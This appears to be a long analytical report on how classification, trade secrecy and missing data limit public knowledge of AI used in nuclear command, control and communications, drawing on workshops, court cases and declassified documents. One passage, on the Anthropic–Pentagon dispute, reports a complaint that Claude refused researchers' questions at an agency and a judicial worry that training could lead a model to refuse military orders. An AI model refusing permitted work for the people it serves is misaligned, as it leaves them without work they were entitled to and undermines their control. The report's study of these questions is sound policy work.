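# Secrecy in research on AI in nuclear weapons systems, and the case for controlled data-sharing

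## Nuclear command systems and the AI used in them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn a country's leaders of an attack and carry their orders to its nuclear forces. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s. Nuclear-armed states are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to NC3 and to the intelligence and planning systems that feed it. The term "nuclear AI" covers all such software, from hand-written rules to language models, whether it runs inside the nuclear forces or in a system that informs decisions about them. Most evidence of how well this software works is secret by law, so legislators, foreign governments, AI companies and university researchers have to judge its risks largely from public information.

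### How NC3 works

The United States publishes an outline of its NC3. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, including early-warning satellites, radars, fixed and airborne command posts, telephone lines and satellite links. They describe a patchwork of systems that separate programmes built over decades. The last significant upgrade was in the 1980s, and a long modernisation is now under way.

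The Pentagon divides the work into five functions. The list appears in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, and the same five names were already in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007):

- **Situation monitoring:** gathering and judging information on friendly and hostile forces, including warning of an attack.
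- **Planning:** preparing options for the use of nuclear weapons, and changing them as a crisis develops.
- **Decision-making:** the reviews and consultations that leaders hold when they consider using or moving the weapons.
- **Force management:** assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.
- **Force direction:** sending orders to use, stop using or disable the weapons, and blocking any use that nobody authorised.

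A warning of missile attack passes through four steps, which the Department of Defense calls surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Satellites and radars detect an event. Analysts and software combine the readings with intelligence. Operators then check the result on automated displays and by voice with the sensor sites. Finally, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, judges whether an attack on North America is in progress, and that judgement goes by emergency conference call to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. To make the judgement more credible, the Pentagon looks for two independent sources that work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect a missile's launch within minutes, and ground radars track it later in its flight, so a fault that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor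 is less likely to cause one in the other. An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in under thirty minutes, and all four steps and any action the President decides on must fit within that time.

### "Always/never" and the two ways a warning can be wrong

American NC3 must meet two requirements that specialists call "always/never". When the President orders a launch, the forces must always be able to carry it out, even after an attack has wrecked part of the network. At all other times, weapons must never be launched or go off, whether by accident or through someone acting without the President's authority. Cortino and Murphy note that the two requirements conflict. An extra lock or confirmation that guards against an unauthorised launch can also fail when a genuine order comes.

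Warning systems can make a related pair of errors. A false alarm reports an attack that is not happening, and a missed attack is a real one that the system reports too late to matter or not at all. Designers can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, because a system that reports on fainter evidence will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. A missed attack threatens the "always" half of the requirement, because missiles could destroy forces and command posts before any order goes out. A false alarm is harder to classify under the requirement, because if a President launched in response to one, the order would be authorised and safeguards against unauthorised use would not stop it.

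The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that a system reports as an attack. Even a tiny rate matters because real attacks are so rare. For example, a hypothetical system that examines 10,000 harmless events a year and mistakes one for an attack has a false alarm rate of only 0.01 per cent, but it produces a false alarm every year, and in a year without an attack it produces no other kind. The rate of missed attacks is even harder to know. No country has ever come under nuclear missile attack, so engineers have to estimate this rate from tests, exercises and simulations.

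Warning systems have given false alarms. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that several American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and did not report an attack to his superiors.

### Three kinds of program and their reported places

*Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), contains the clearest public attempt to say which kinds of AI are used in which parts of American NC3. It records an unclassified workshop in February 2025 that brought together 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and philanthropy. FAS is a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945.

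The oldest kind is the rule-based program, which FAS calls "classic AI". Programmers write its behaviour as if/then statements, such as "if the heat signature is this bright and moves along this path, then report a launch". The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace a mistake back to the rule that caused it. According to FAS, American nuclear forces use these programs today at several points, for example to fuse data from multiple command centres for early warning. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) similarly describes rule-based software that identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes the result to human operators for validation. The Soviet Union took rules much further with its Perimetr system, which would enable a nuclear launch without further action by leaders once they had switched it on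 and certain conditions held.

A machine-learning program finds patterns in a large set of examples, such as satellite images that people have labelled "missile launcher" or "lorry", and applies those patterns to new cases, rather than following rules written by people. This suits tasks for which no one could write down the rules. It also means that the program can behave in ways its designers did not foresee, especially when real conditions differ from the training examples. FAS judged in 2025 that the United States was "likely exploring" machine learning for its nuclear forces.

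Generative models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a newer branch of machine learning that produces text, images or sound. They can summarise reports or draft a plan, but they can also produce fluent falsehoods. Public reporting does not make clear whether any of them is used in NC3, according to the paper Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson of FAS wrote for the workshop.

This three-way placement is an informed reading of public information, and the boundaries between its categories are not sharp. Mishra and Reiner describe a NORAD program called Pathfinder, which fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. FAS assigns that job to classic AI, but Mishra and Reiner list Pathfinder under machine learning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software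 for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to decide whether it was likely to be a missile. Agahi still describes the existing warning systems as semi-automated, with people interpreting the incoming data.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held a second workshop in February 2026, with more than 60 participants. The resulting publication, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), treats AI as already present in parts of NC3 but does not repeat the sorting by kind. It includes a paper by Austin Long, a nuclear scholar at MIT who once worked on strategic stability for the Joint Staff, that describes a use of AI that goes beyond "exploring". The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already uses machine learning for much of its first pass over satellite images, because there are too many for people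 to look through. Much American targeting, nuclear and conventional, is based on those images. On Long's account, then, machine learning already plays a part in nuclear planning, though at a stage before NC3 itself.

Generative AI could arrive the same way. According to a Pentagon account in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, an AI-assisted intelligence report in spring 2026 wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying components related to nuclear weapons, and nearly led to an American operation to board it. An analyst had apparently used a chatbot. The account is second-hand and the chatbot was not part of NC3, so it at most illustrates how a false alarm might start outside the nuclear system.

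### Why decision support causes more concern than maintenance

Participants at the 2025 workshop broadly agreed that AI for maintenance carries little risk and may even make the forces safer. A program that predicts when a pump or circuit board will fail can learn from a long record of real failures, and a technician can check its predictions by inspecting the part. A wrong prediction wastes a spare part or, at worst, leads to a breakdown that other equipment should cover. Long says the same of force management as a whole, partly because its logistics and upkeep resemble civilian work where AI is already familiar.

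Decision support means software that helps leaders understand a crisis or choose a response, and it has none of those advantages. There have been very few real nuclear crises, so developers might train a system on invented ones. Nobody can directly check whether a rival intends to attack. Leaders may have only minutes to act on the system's answer, and people under time pressure tend to rely on machines. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which funded both workshops, discussed this tendency, called automation bias, in a paper for the first workshop. He doubted that officers would often overrule a system that reported a launch, and thought Petrov's conduct would be particularly hard to repeat. Presentation alone could influence a decision. Wolfsthal contrasted a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected".

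There is no sharp line between harmless help and dangerous advice. Long starts from the "Black Book", a paper binder of reference material for a President who has to decide quickly. He imagines the same pages on a tablet, which then gains links to databases, then offers information the President seems to want but has not asked for, and finally recommends courses of action with their pros and cons. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but probably adds risk. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", while keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to the President's decision. Participants at both workshops disagreed about whether acceleration is a benefit at all. Some hoped that faster analysis would leave leaders more time to think, and others expected it to push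 them into deciding sooner.

The stakes of using AI in early warning fall somewhere between those of using it for maintenance and using it to advise a President, and opinion on it is divided. In 2025 the participants counted classic warning software among the low-stakes uses. A year later some worried that AI fusion of warning data could add to the risk of accidental error. Long thinks the danger of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with that of a false alarm from today's semi-automated process. He may well be right, but he gives no rate for either kind of false alarm. To check his claim, an outsider would need the present system's record and its replacement's test results.

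### How far it has gone, and who wants to know

Two assessments from 2026 give different impressions of how quickly AI is entering nuclear weapons systems. In June, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts of military AI, told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said work continued in some areas, such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but the department was focused on intelligence analysis, conventional planning and operations, and office work. In September, Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support.

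Both assessments can be true, because Williams counts systems that feed nuclear decisions, while Scharre and Depp describe the Pentagon's priorities. If AI reaches nuclear forces mainly through general-purpose intelligence and planning tools, it can spread there without being a nuclear priority. Old equipment also slows adoption. FAS found in 2025 that much of American NC3 was too old to run modern AI. But Williams was arguing for new safety reviews, and neither Williams's assessment nor Scharre and Depp's is based on a public inventory of the systems in use.

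Several groups have reason to want firmer information about how AI is used in nuclear command systems. Congress declared in its defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, but it can hardly tell whether that holds without knowing what the AI does. Participants at the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging a proposed use. FAS reports that China and the United States each assume the other is pursuing nuclear AI to their detriment. A government that fears its adversary has connected warning sensors to an automatic launch system may act on that fear, whether or not it is true. Public pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear use do not resolve these concerns, because no one has agreed what control means in practice.

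Participants in the 2026 workshop observed that AI developers often know too little about nuclear operations to anticipate how their models would behave there. Academics would like to test claims such as Long's about false alarms, and to learn from the military's years of using narrow AI for warning and signals intelligence.

The same facts could help an enemy, who might use details of a warning system's errors to blind or fool it. What can people without access to the secrets establish about nuclear AI, and could they learn more without the secrets getting out?

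## What classification is, and how it differs from other kinds of opacity

Opacity, the inability to see how a system works or is used, has several causes in nuclear AI, and how much more outsiders could learn depends on the cause. The most obvious is classification, a legal rule that restricts information to people who hold a clearance and need it for their work. Saltini (2025) wrote in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that most information about the command systems of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States is classified, so outsiders can form only an approximate picture of them. There are four other causes: governments are sometimes deliberately vague about their nuclear policies, AI companies keep trade secrets, some programs are too complex for even their makers to explain, and some data do not exist because nuclear war has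 hardly any history. Opening government files would therefore remove only part of the opacity.

### Levels, clearances and compartments

Two American legal regimes cover nuclear secrets. One applies to defence and foreign policy in general, and the other to nuclear weapons in particular. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, Congress has fixed some aspects of classification by statute, but presidents have more often made the rules by executive order. Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, laid down the present general rules, and no later order appears to have replaced them. An official may classify a piece of information only if four conditions hold:

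- The official has authority to classify, either directly from the President or by delegation.
- The information belongs to the US government, or the government controls it, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, which include military plans and operations, intelligence sources, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.
- The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that a leak could reasonably cause.

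The classification level depends on the damage expected from a leak. Information is Confidential if a leak could cause "damage", Secret if it could cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage".

A clearance does not give access to every file at its level. Besides the clearance, which is a favourable decision on eligibility, a reader must sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the particular information. A Top Secret clearance alone does not entitle a radar engineer to read Top Secret files on submarine patrols. Agencies may waive the need to know for historians and some former officials, but the order contains no similar waiver for an engineer who wants to test a system now in use.

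The heads of a few departments can restrict some secrets further by creating special access programmes, which limit access to a short list of people. They can do this when the threat to the information is exceptional and the usual conditions for access would not protect it well enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have a further category, Nuclear Command and Control Extremely Sensitive Information, for the most sensitive details of nuclear command.

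Two lesser-known rules affect anyone who wants to publish research based on secret data. People who extract or summarise classified information must carry its markings into the new document, so a test report that reproduces secret sensor readings is itself secret. Under Obama's order, they must put the secret part in a separate annex whenever practicable if it is small, so that the rest can circulate. Officials can also classify a compilation of individually harmless items if the combination reveals something sensitive. For example, ten thousand radar tracks might together reveal gaps in the radar's coverage. An agency could therefore refuse to release a dataset for testing AI even if it would release any single record in it.

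The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. When they seriously doubt the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified. They give most secrets an expiry date within ten years, or within twenty-five if the information is more sensitive. These limits depend on officials applying them well. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo in which the Pentagon blamed "dysfunction" on its own outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information. If the memo is right, some military information stays secret mainly because the process for releasing it is slow.

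### Restricted Data and where nuclear AI falls

Congress set separate rules for nuclear weapons information in the Atomic Energy Act. The 1954 version defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has since removed from the category. New information about warhead design is restricted from the moment someone creates it, without any official having to decide that it is secret. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

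The general rules cover only information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned. The Act contains no such limit, so as written it can cover a private citizen's own calculations. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, and no higher court ruled on it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which considers the Act as a model for making some AI research secret, notes that American courts presume a ban on publication to be unconstitutional unless the threat to public safety is direct, immediate and irreparable. It is therefore uncertain how far the Act binds people outside government.

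Warhead design is plainly Restricted Data. A middle category, Formerly Restricted Data, is still classified despite its name. It covers facts that the Departments of Energy and Defense jointly judge to concern mainly the military use of the weapons, such as how many there are and where they are stored. Command procedures and warning data fall mainly under the general rules. A missile-warning satellite is not an atomic weapon, so data on its performance fall outside the Act's definition, but they fit the executive order's categories of military operations and system capabilities.

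Some systems fall under both regimes. The locks inside a warhead that prevent unauthorised use are part of the weapon's design, and a war plan can contain both kinds of information. A reviewer who wanted to follow an order from the President to the warhead would need access under both regimes. But the uses of AI that worry specialists most, in early warning and in advice to leaders, fall mainly under rules that a president can change without Congress.

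France, like the United States, treats weapon design and nuclear operations separately. Its heritage code, which governs public archives, permanently bars access to any record that would help someone design, make, use or locate nuclear weapons. The limit for defence secrets is usually fifty years, but since a 2021 amendment, records of how the French deterrent is organised, operated and protected can stay closed for longer, with no fixed end date, until they lose their operational value.

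Russia's 1993 law on state secrets has a single list that includes strategic plans, documents for commanding forces in battle, the development and production of nuclear munitions, and the methods of protecting those munitions from unauthorised use. A Russian officer who wanted to reassure Americans about safeguards against an unauthorised launch would therefore need permission to reveal a state secret. The law sets three levels of secrecy and a normal limit of thirty years, which officials can extend in exceptional cases.

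### Four causes of ignorance besides classification

Governments usually classify information about what they have, but they can also be deliberately ambiguous about what they would do. The British government says openly that it is deliberately ambiguous about when, how and on what scale it would consider using nuclear weapons, because it thinks uncertainty deters attackers. States' pledges of human control are similarly vague. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that states had not defined which actions must stay with people, but did not establish how much of this vagueness is tactical. Some governments may have a detailed policy that they prefer not to publish, and opening their files would reveal it. Others may not have settled on a policy, in which case opening the files could reveal only that they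 lack one.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. For an AI company, this can include the training data, the methods used to shape a model's behaviour, and the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the finished model). Unlike classification, trade secrecy does not require an official to find a risk to national security, and a security clearance does not entitle anyone to see the information. The company can reveal it at any time, to everyone or only to a customer who promises confidentiality. A government can also make access a condition of buying the product, but the company can refuse to sell on those terms.

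A model can also be opaque to the people who made it. Saltini explains that deep-learning models, the kind behind today's chatbots, learn correlations from huge amounts of data by adjusting up to trillions of parameters. Their makers can read every parameter but can explain only in limited respects how the parameters turn a given input into an output. Su and colleagues cite a Chinese specialist, Lu Chuanying, who warned that this opacity in nuclear control systems would lead people to doubt the systems' decisions in an emergency.

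Saltini argues that models simple enough to understand tend to perform worse. This fairly describes the trade-off a designer faces, but it applies less well to research on finished models. Researchers can study the inside of a trained model without weakening it, although so far they can explain only parts of what they find. They need the weights to do this, so trade secrecy can prevent outsiders from reducing the opacity that comes from a model's complexity.

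The last cause is that the data do not exist. Su and colleagues point out that there have been too few real nuclear crises to train a machine-learning system well. Designers of simulations and war games have to assume how the people and machines in them behave. The same shortage weakens statistical claims about a system's reliability, even when the people making them have full security clearance.

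### What disclosure would supply in four cases

Disclosure would provide most of the information needed to calculate the false alarm rate of a warning system that has been running for years, because its operators can examine sensor readings and records of past alerts. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a false alarm. An operator may dismiss one reading within seconds, while a much more serious false alarm reaches the emergency conference call. The rate is the share of harmless events that the system mistakes for attacks, so calculating it also requires a count of the harmless events it judged correctly, which operators may not have kept. A new AI filter would have test results but no operating record. The rate of missed attacks can't be calculated from any archive, because no attack has ever come.

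The supplier that built a model has its training data, or at least had it when training began, and could disclose it. Declassification would not make the data available if the government never received it. A reviewer with the data could check, for example, whether it included images of mobile missile launchers under snow or camouflage for a model meant to recognise them, or many war games in which the players escalate for a planning model. The data alone would not show what the model had learned from it.

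**Why a model gave a certain output.** Suppose a program labels a lorry as a missile launcher. If the program is rule-based, disclosing the code and the image would be enough to explain the label. If it is a deep-learning model, an investigator who had the image, weights and settings could run it again and change the image bit by bit to see what altered the label. This might show that the label depended on a shadow beside the vehicle, which would be useful to know. But it would not fully explain how the model reached its answer, and the developer does not have a full explanation either.

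Disclosure would reveal very little about how leaders would act on a machine's warning in a real attack. Governments could release launch procedures, records of exercises and accounts of past false alarms, which would show what leaders are supposed to do and how some officers behaved. But people in an exercise usually know that no missiles are coming, and Petrov's decision in 1983 shows only how one officer treated one false alarm. A president could promise never to launch on a computer's warning alone. That would reduce deliberate ambiguity, but no one, including the president, can be sure what the president would do with a few minutes left.

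A demand for "more transparency" could therefore call for a request to a defence ministry, a clause in a commercial contract, or more research into how models work. In the fourth case, none of these would give a reliable answer.

### When a commercial model runs on a secret network

Classification and trade secrecy both apply when a government installs a company's language model on a classified network. The company trains the model on its own computers and supplies a copy, which runs on systems cut off from the public internet. Analysts' questions and the model's answers stay with the government. The company therefore may not see how people use the model, and the government may not know how the company made it.

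This arrangement spread quickly in 2026. In February only Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had a model in classified settings, through third parties, according to Reuters' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*. Setty (2026) reported in *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* that by 1 May the Pentagon had announced agreements to admit AI from Nvidia, Google and SpaceX. These agreements do not show that any of the models is part of nuclear command. But a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reproduced in The Telegraph India's *Anthropic says no to US govt on AI-based mass surveillance*, listed work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, which can inform nuclear decisions.

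Anthropic and the Pentagon then disagreed over the terms of use, and the lawsuits made parts of the arrangement public. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the company wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be allowed to use the models for "all lawful purposes" and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

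A developer without access to its model on a customer's secret networks can write limits into a contract, but it has no direct way to check that the customer keeps to them. Amodei said in his statement that the two restrictions had not, "to our knowledge", held back military use of Claude, a natural qualification from a company whose customer works in secret. In April, Anthropic told an appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude after deployment on secret military networks, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) treated the company's lack of access as undisputed and noted that the government had backed away from its earlier claim of a "backdoor".

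Information did pass between the government and Anthropic. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government's evidence included a complaint that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved such problems, so the company must have learned something about them. Company staff may also work closely with the military. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that his outlet had to sue to obtain. They show that the Pentagon expected AI companies to help shape how the armed forces used their tools. An engineer with a clearance might therefore see a great deal, but could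 not lawfully share it with an uncleared colleague, even one responsible for the model's safety.

The government's own lack of knowledge became an issue in the second case. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision under a different statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority thought the way Anthropic had trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access the model afterwards. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges also relied on the possibility that Anthropic could supply updates. The ruling, which Anthropic has challenged, did not settle how likely Claude was to refuse an order. But the same worry applies to other developers' models, because training shapes how a model behaves, and a buyer who did not see the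 training has to discover that behaviour by testing and use.

The Pentagon has since moved most of this work to other suppliers. Emil Michael, its head of technology, told reporters in September that the move was about 90 per cent complete and argued that relying on one company's model had been a mistake. Having several suppliers protects the military if one withdraws or falls behind. It does less to close the gap in knowledge. The California court recorded the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the replacements come from companies that also keep trade secrets.

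Testing models before purchase could narrow the gap, and the US government has started to arrange such tests for cyber risks. A June 2026 order by President Trump set up a framework for developers to give agencies access to their most advanced models 30 days before releasing them to anyone else. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), participation is voluntary, and the process for deciding which models qualify is to be classified. Agencies could learn how a model behaves without learning how the company built it. The company might learn that its model had crossed a threshold, but most of its staff could not see how the government had measured it.

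### The reported plan to train models on secret data

So far the division has been fairly simple, with the company's secrets going into making the model and the government's entering only when people used it. A plan reported in March 2026 would mix the two. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* relays an MIT Technology Review report that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Models on secret networks could already read classified documents to answer a question, but they did not learn from them permanently. Training would build information from surveillance reports or battlefield assessments into the weights.

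The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* gives further details from the same report. Training would take place in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. Officials would first test how well models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. All of this comes from one unnamed defence official, who described plans under discussion. Vincent's September article mentions "military-tuned" models, but a company can tune a model for military work on public material, so the phrase does not confirm that the plan went ahead.

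Such training would make both kinds of secrecy harder to lift. Because a model can sometimes repeat passages from its training data, the government would probably have to treat the new weights as secret too, and the developer's ordinary researchers could no longer examine them. The developer would know what data was used in the first part of the training and the government would know what was used in the second, so neither would automatically have a full list.

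Training AI models on classified data could also weaken the government's own compartments. Fortune (2026) quoted Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, as saying that if every analyst's AI assistant held all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". An analyst who works on Iraq does not need to read reports from secret agents on Chinese military technology, but a model trained on both might draw on either in its answers. The Pentagon could train a separate model for each compartment, but each model would have less data to learn from. Each model's test results would also be restricted to its compartment, so a reviewer would need access to every compartment to compare the models.

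## What open sources reveal, and what later disclosures showed they had missed

Researchers without clearances have learned a good deal about nuclear command from open sources, meaning lawfully public material such as budgets, contracts, official statements, military journals and declassified records. Each kind of source can mislead in its own way, so careful researchers check one against another.

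### How outside researchers work

Every year the Pentagon sends Congress thousands of pages justifying its spending. A typical entry gives a sum, a short description and some milestones. A researcher can follow a programme over several years and see whether its money moves from research to purchasing, which usually means a prototype is becoming equipment. But secret programmes appear only under code names or inside larger totals. NC3 includes more than 200 separate programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a piece of software for one sensor or command post may never get its own budget line.

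Contract announcements name a supplier, a price and a purpose, but companies write many of them to impress customers and investors. GDIT (2025), a large government contractor, announced a $1.5 billion contract to modernise computing at US Strategic Command, and mentioned both AI and "critical nuclear command and control systems" in the sub-heading. GovConWire, a trade publication, wrote that the AI would go into "enterprise data systems", which could mean little more than the databases that a large headquarters needs. Someone who read only GDIT's sub-heading might conclude that Strategic Command had bought AI for launching missiles.

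Commanders' speeches and testimony show what the military wants and the reasons it gives, but they leave out classified material. At a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025), a senator listed Russian and Chinese threats to American satellites, said these were only the ones the committee could discuss in public, and left the rest for a classified session. Officers' articles in military journals give more technical detail than speeches, but an officer who proposes a use of AI may be trying to persuade superiors who have not agreed to it.

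Interviews can reveal how a policy came about, which no budget document would show. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, recalled proposing in 2021 that the United States rule out letting AI decide on nuclear use. Defence officials thought the idea odd and asked why anyone would do such a thing. He said the pledge got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because they had more pressing matters to argue about. But former officials must still keep secrets. In the same conversation, Pranay Vaddi, who had worked on arms control at the National Security Council, said that how each country is bringing AI into its military is "obviously a well-kept secret".

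Some of the public's ignorance comes from neglect. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that scholars have given less attention to the modernisation of American NC3 than to the new missiles, submarines and bombers. If more people read the existing public record, they would probably find things that have been overlooked.

Readers of open sources can also infer too much from them. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* uses contracts, government documents and commanders' statements to argue that the AI used in the American campaign against Iran is coming to the nuclear arsenal. One of its examples is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for a "strategic decision making" platform and reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. This is good evidence that the Air Force buys AI forecasts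 but weak evidence about nuclear command, because the contract description quoted in the article does not mention nuclear forces.

The magazine also reports that the company's product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. It says this might be too low for decisions that could start a nuclear war. But the figure means little without knowing what the product was predicting. A program that predicted every morning that a given country would not fire a missile that day would be right almost every time, but it would miss every launch.

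### What one released document can show

The US Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks, except for the parts that are exempt, such as classified information. In October 2018 the Nautilus Institute, a think tank that studies nuclear risks, asked Strategic Command for documents on NC3. In November 2020 the command released a partly blacked-out instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems, which it had issued only that June. The institute's director published a study of the instruction, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026), more than seven years after the request.

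The instruction sets out how the armed services should estimate whether a weapon will reach its target. Planners calculate the probability of arrival by multiplying four numbers:

*Probability of arrival = PLS × WSR × PTP × (1 − PCLIP)*

PLS is the chance that the weapon survives until launch, WSR is the reliability of the weapon system, PTP is the chance of getting through enemy defences, and PCLIP is the chance of hitting high ground on the way. Planners then multiply the result by the probability that the explosion does the desired damage.

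The services must also estimate the reliability of command and control procedures, which is the probability that a crew receives a valid launch order and does everything needed to carry it out in time. Where feasible, flight tests begin with a practice order so that the services can measure this step too. The result goes into annual reports to help identify weaknesses, but not into the formula above. In Hayes's invented example, a missile works 90 per cent of the time and its crew receives and acts on the order 85 per cent of the time, so the chance of success is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, or about 77 per cent.

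The released pages even include the grading thresholds for a radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos. A connection rate of at least 99 per cent over a year is rated green, and anything below 96 per cent is rated red. Strategic Command withheld the number of tests, the required statistical confidence and the reliability of any deployed system. Under the compilation rule, it also withheld some unclassified passages because together they would have revealed something classified.

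Hayes concludes that the method may give commanders, and especially presidents, false confidence that a nuclear strike would go to plan. The document supports the arithmetic in this argument, but it does not show how commanders interpret the numbers or whether Strategic Command combines them elsewhere with the reliability of its procedures. Leaving the order out may also be sensible if planners want to know what would happen once it arrived.

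His argument about wartime is stronger. He draws on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense. Carter argued that the chance of getting a message through during a nuclear war would change from minute to minute as aircraft moved, batteries ran down and ground stations were lost, so no single percentage could describe it. Even people who see every peacetime test result can't use them to settle how reliable communications would be in a nuclear war.

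Hayes also points out that the instruction has no measures for AI, such as rates of false alarms and missed detections. His reading is fair, but the omission is weak evidence that Strategic Command has no such measures. The instruction covers outgoing orders to weapons and the weapons' flight to their targets, while the AI that most worries specialists would handle incoming warnings. Hayes also acknowledges that the command may have revised the instruction since 2020.

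Even full access would not have answered every question. Hayes quotes General John Hyten, who then led Strategic Command, telling Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months. Hyten added that he could not really explain why the system worked so well, because its builders had put it together fifty years earlier along many different pathways.

### What is visible in the United States, China and Russia

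Budgets, hearings, contract announcements and information requests make American NC3 much easier to study than rival countries' systems. China publishes some military purchasing notices and a large body of military writing. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) used 343 published contracts to study how the Chinese armed forces were buying AI. Such notices can reveal suppliers and ordinary purchases, but are unlikely to include the most sensitive contracts.

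Chinese officials say very little about their nuclear systems, and McGuire told ChinaTalk that they are rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy. Outsiders sometimes learn more from third parties. In October 2019, for example, President Putin announced that Russia was helping China build a missile-attack warning system. According to Vaddi, China's 2024 statement with the United States on human control of nuclear weapons was much simpler than the American pledge of 2022. The 2022 pledge covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision, so it extends at least in principle to software that supplies information.

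Researchers who study Russia rely heavily on interviews with serving commanders, military journals, and the memoirs and testimony of retired Soviet officers. These sources cover the 1980s better than the present. The Russian government has also published less about its spending since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. As a result, the public evidence on Perimetr, a Soviet system, is better than the evidence on any machine-learning program that Russia's nuclear forces may now be using.

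This difference in visibility makes comparisons between countries unreliable. A researcher who counted public references to nuclear AI would find many more for the United States than for Russia, and might mistakenly conclude from the count alone that the United States had gone further. American planners could make the opposite mistake and assume that a rival that disclosed little was hiding a great deal. The record does not show which conclusion is closer to the truth.

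### Is generative AI used in American NC3?

Saltini (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Strategy Under Trump 2.0*, called much of the debate on AI in nuclear decision-making speculative, partly for lack of official documents. Analysts using open sources can reduce the speculation by asking whether each piece of evidence shows an official's interest, a contract, a test or operational use.

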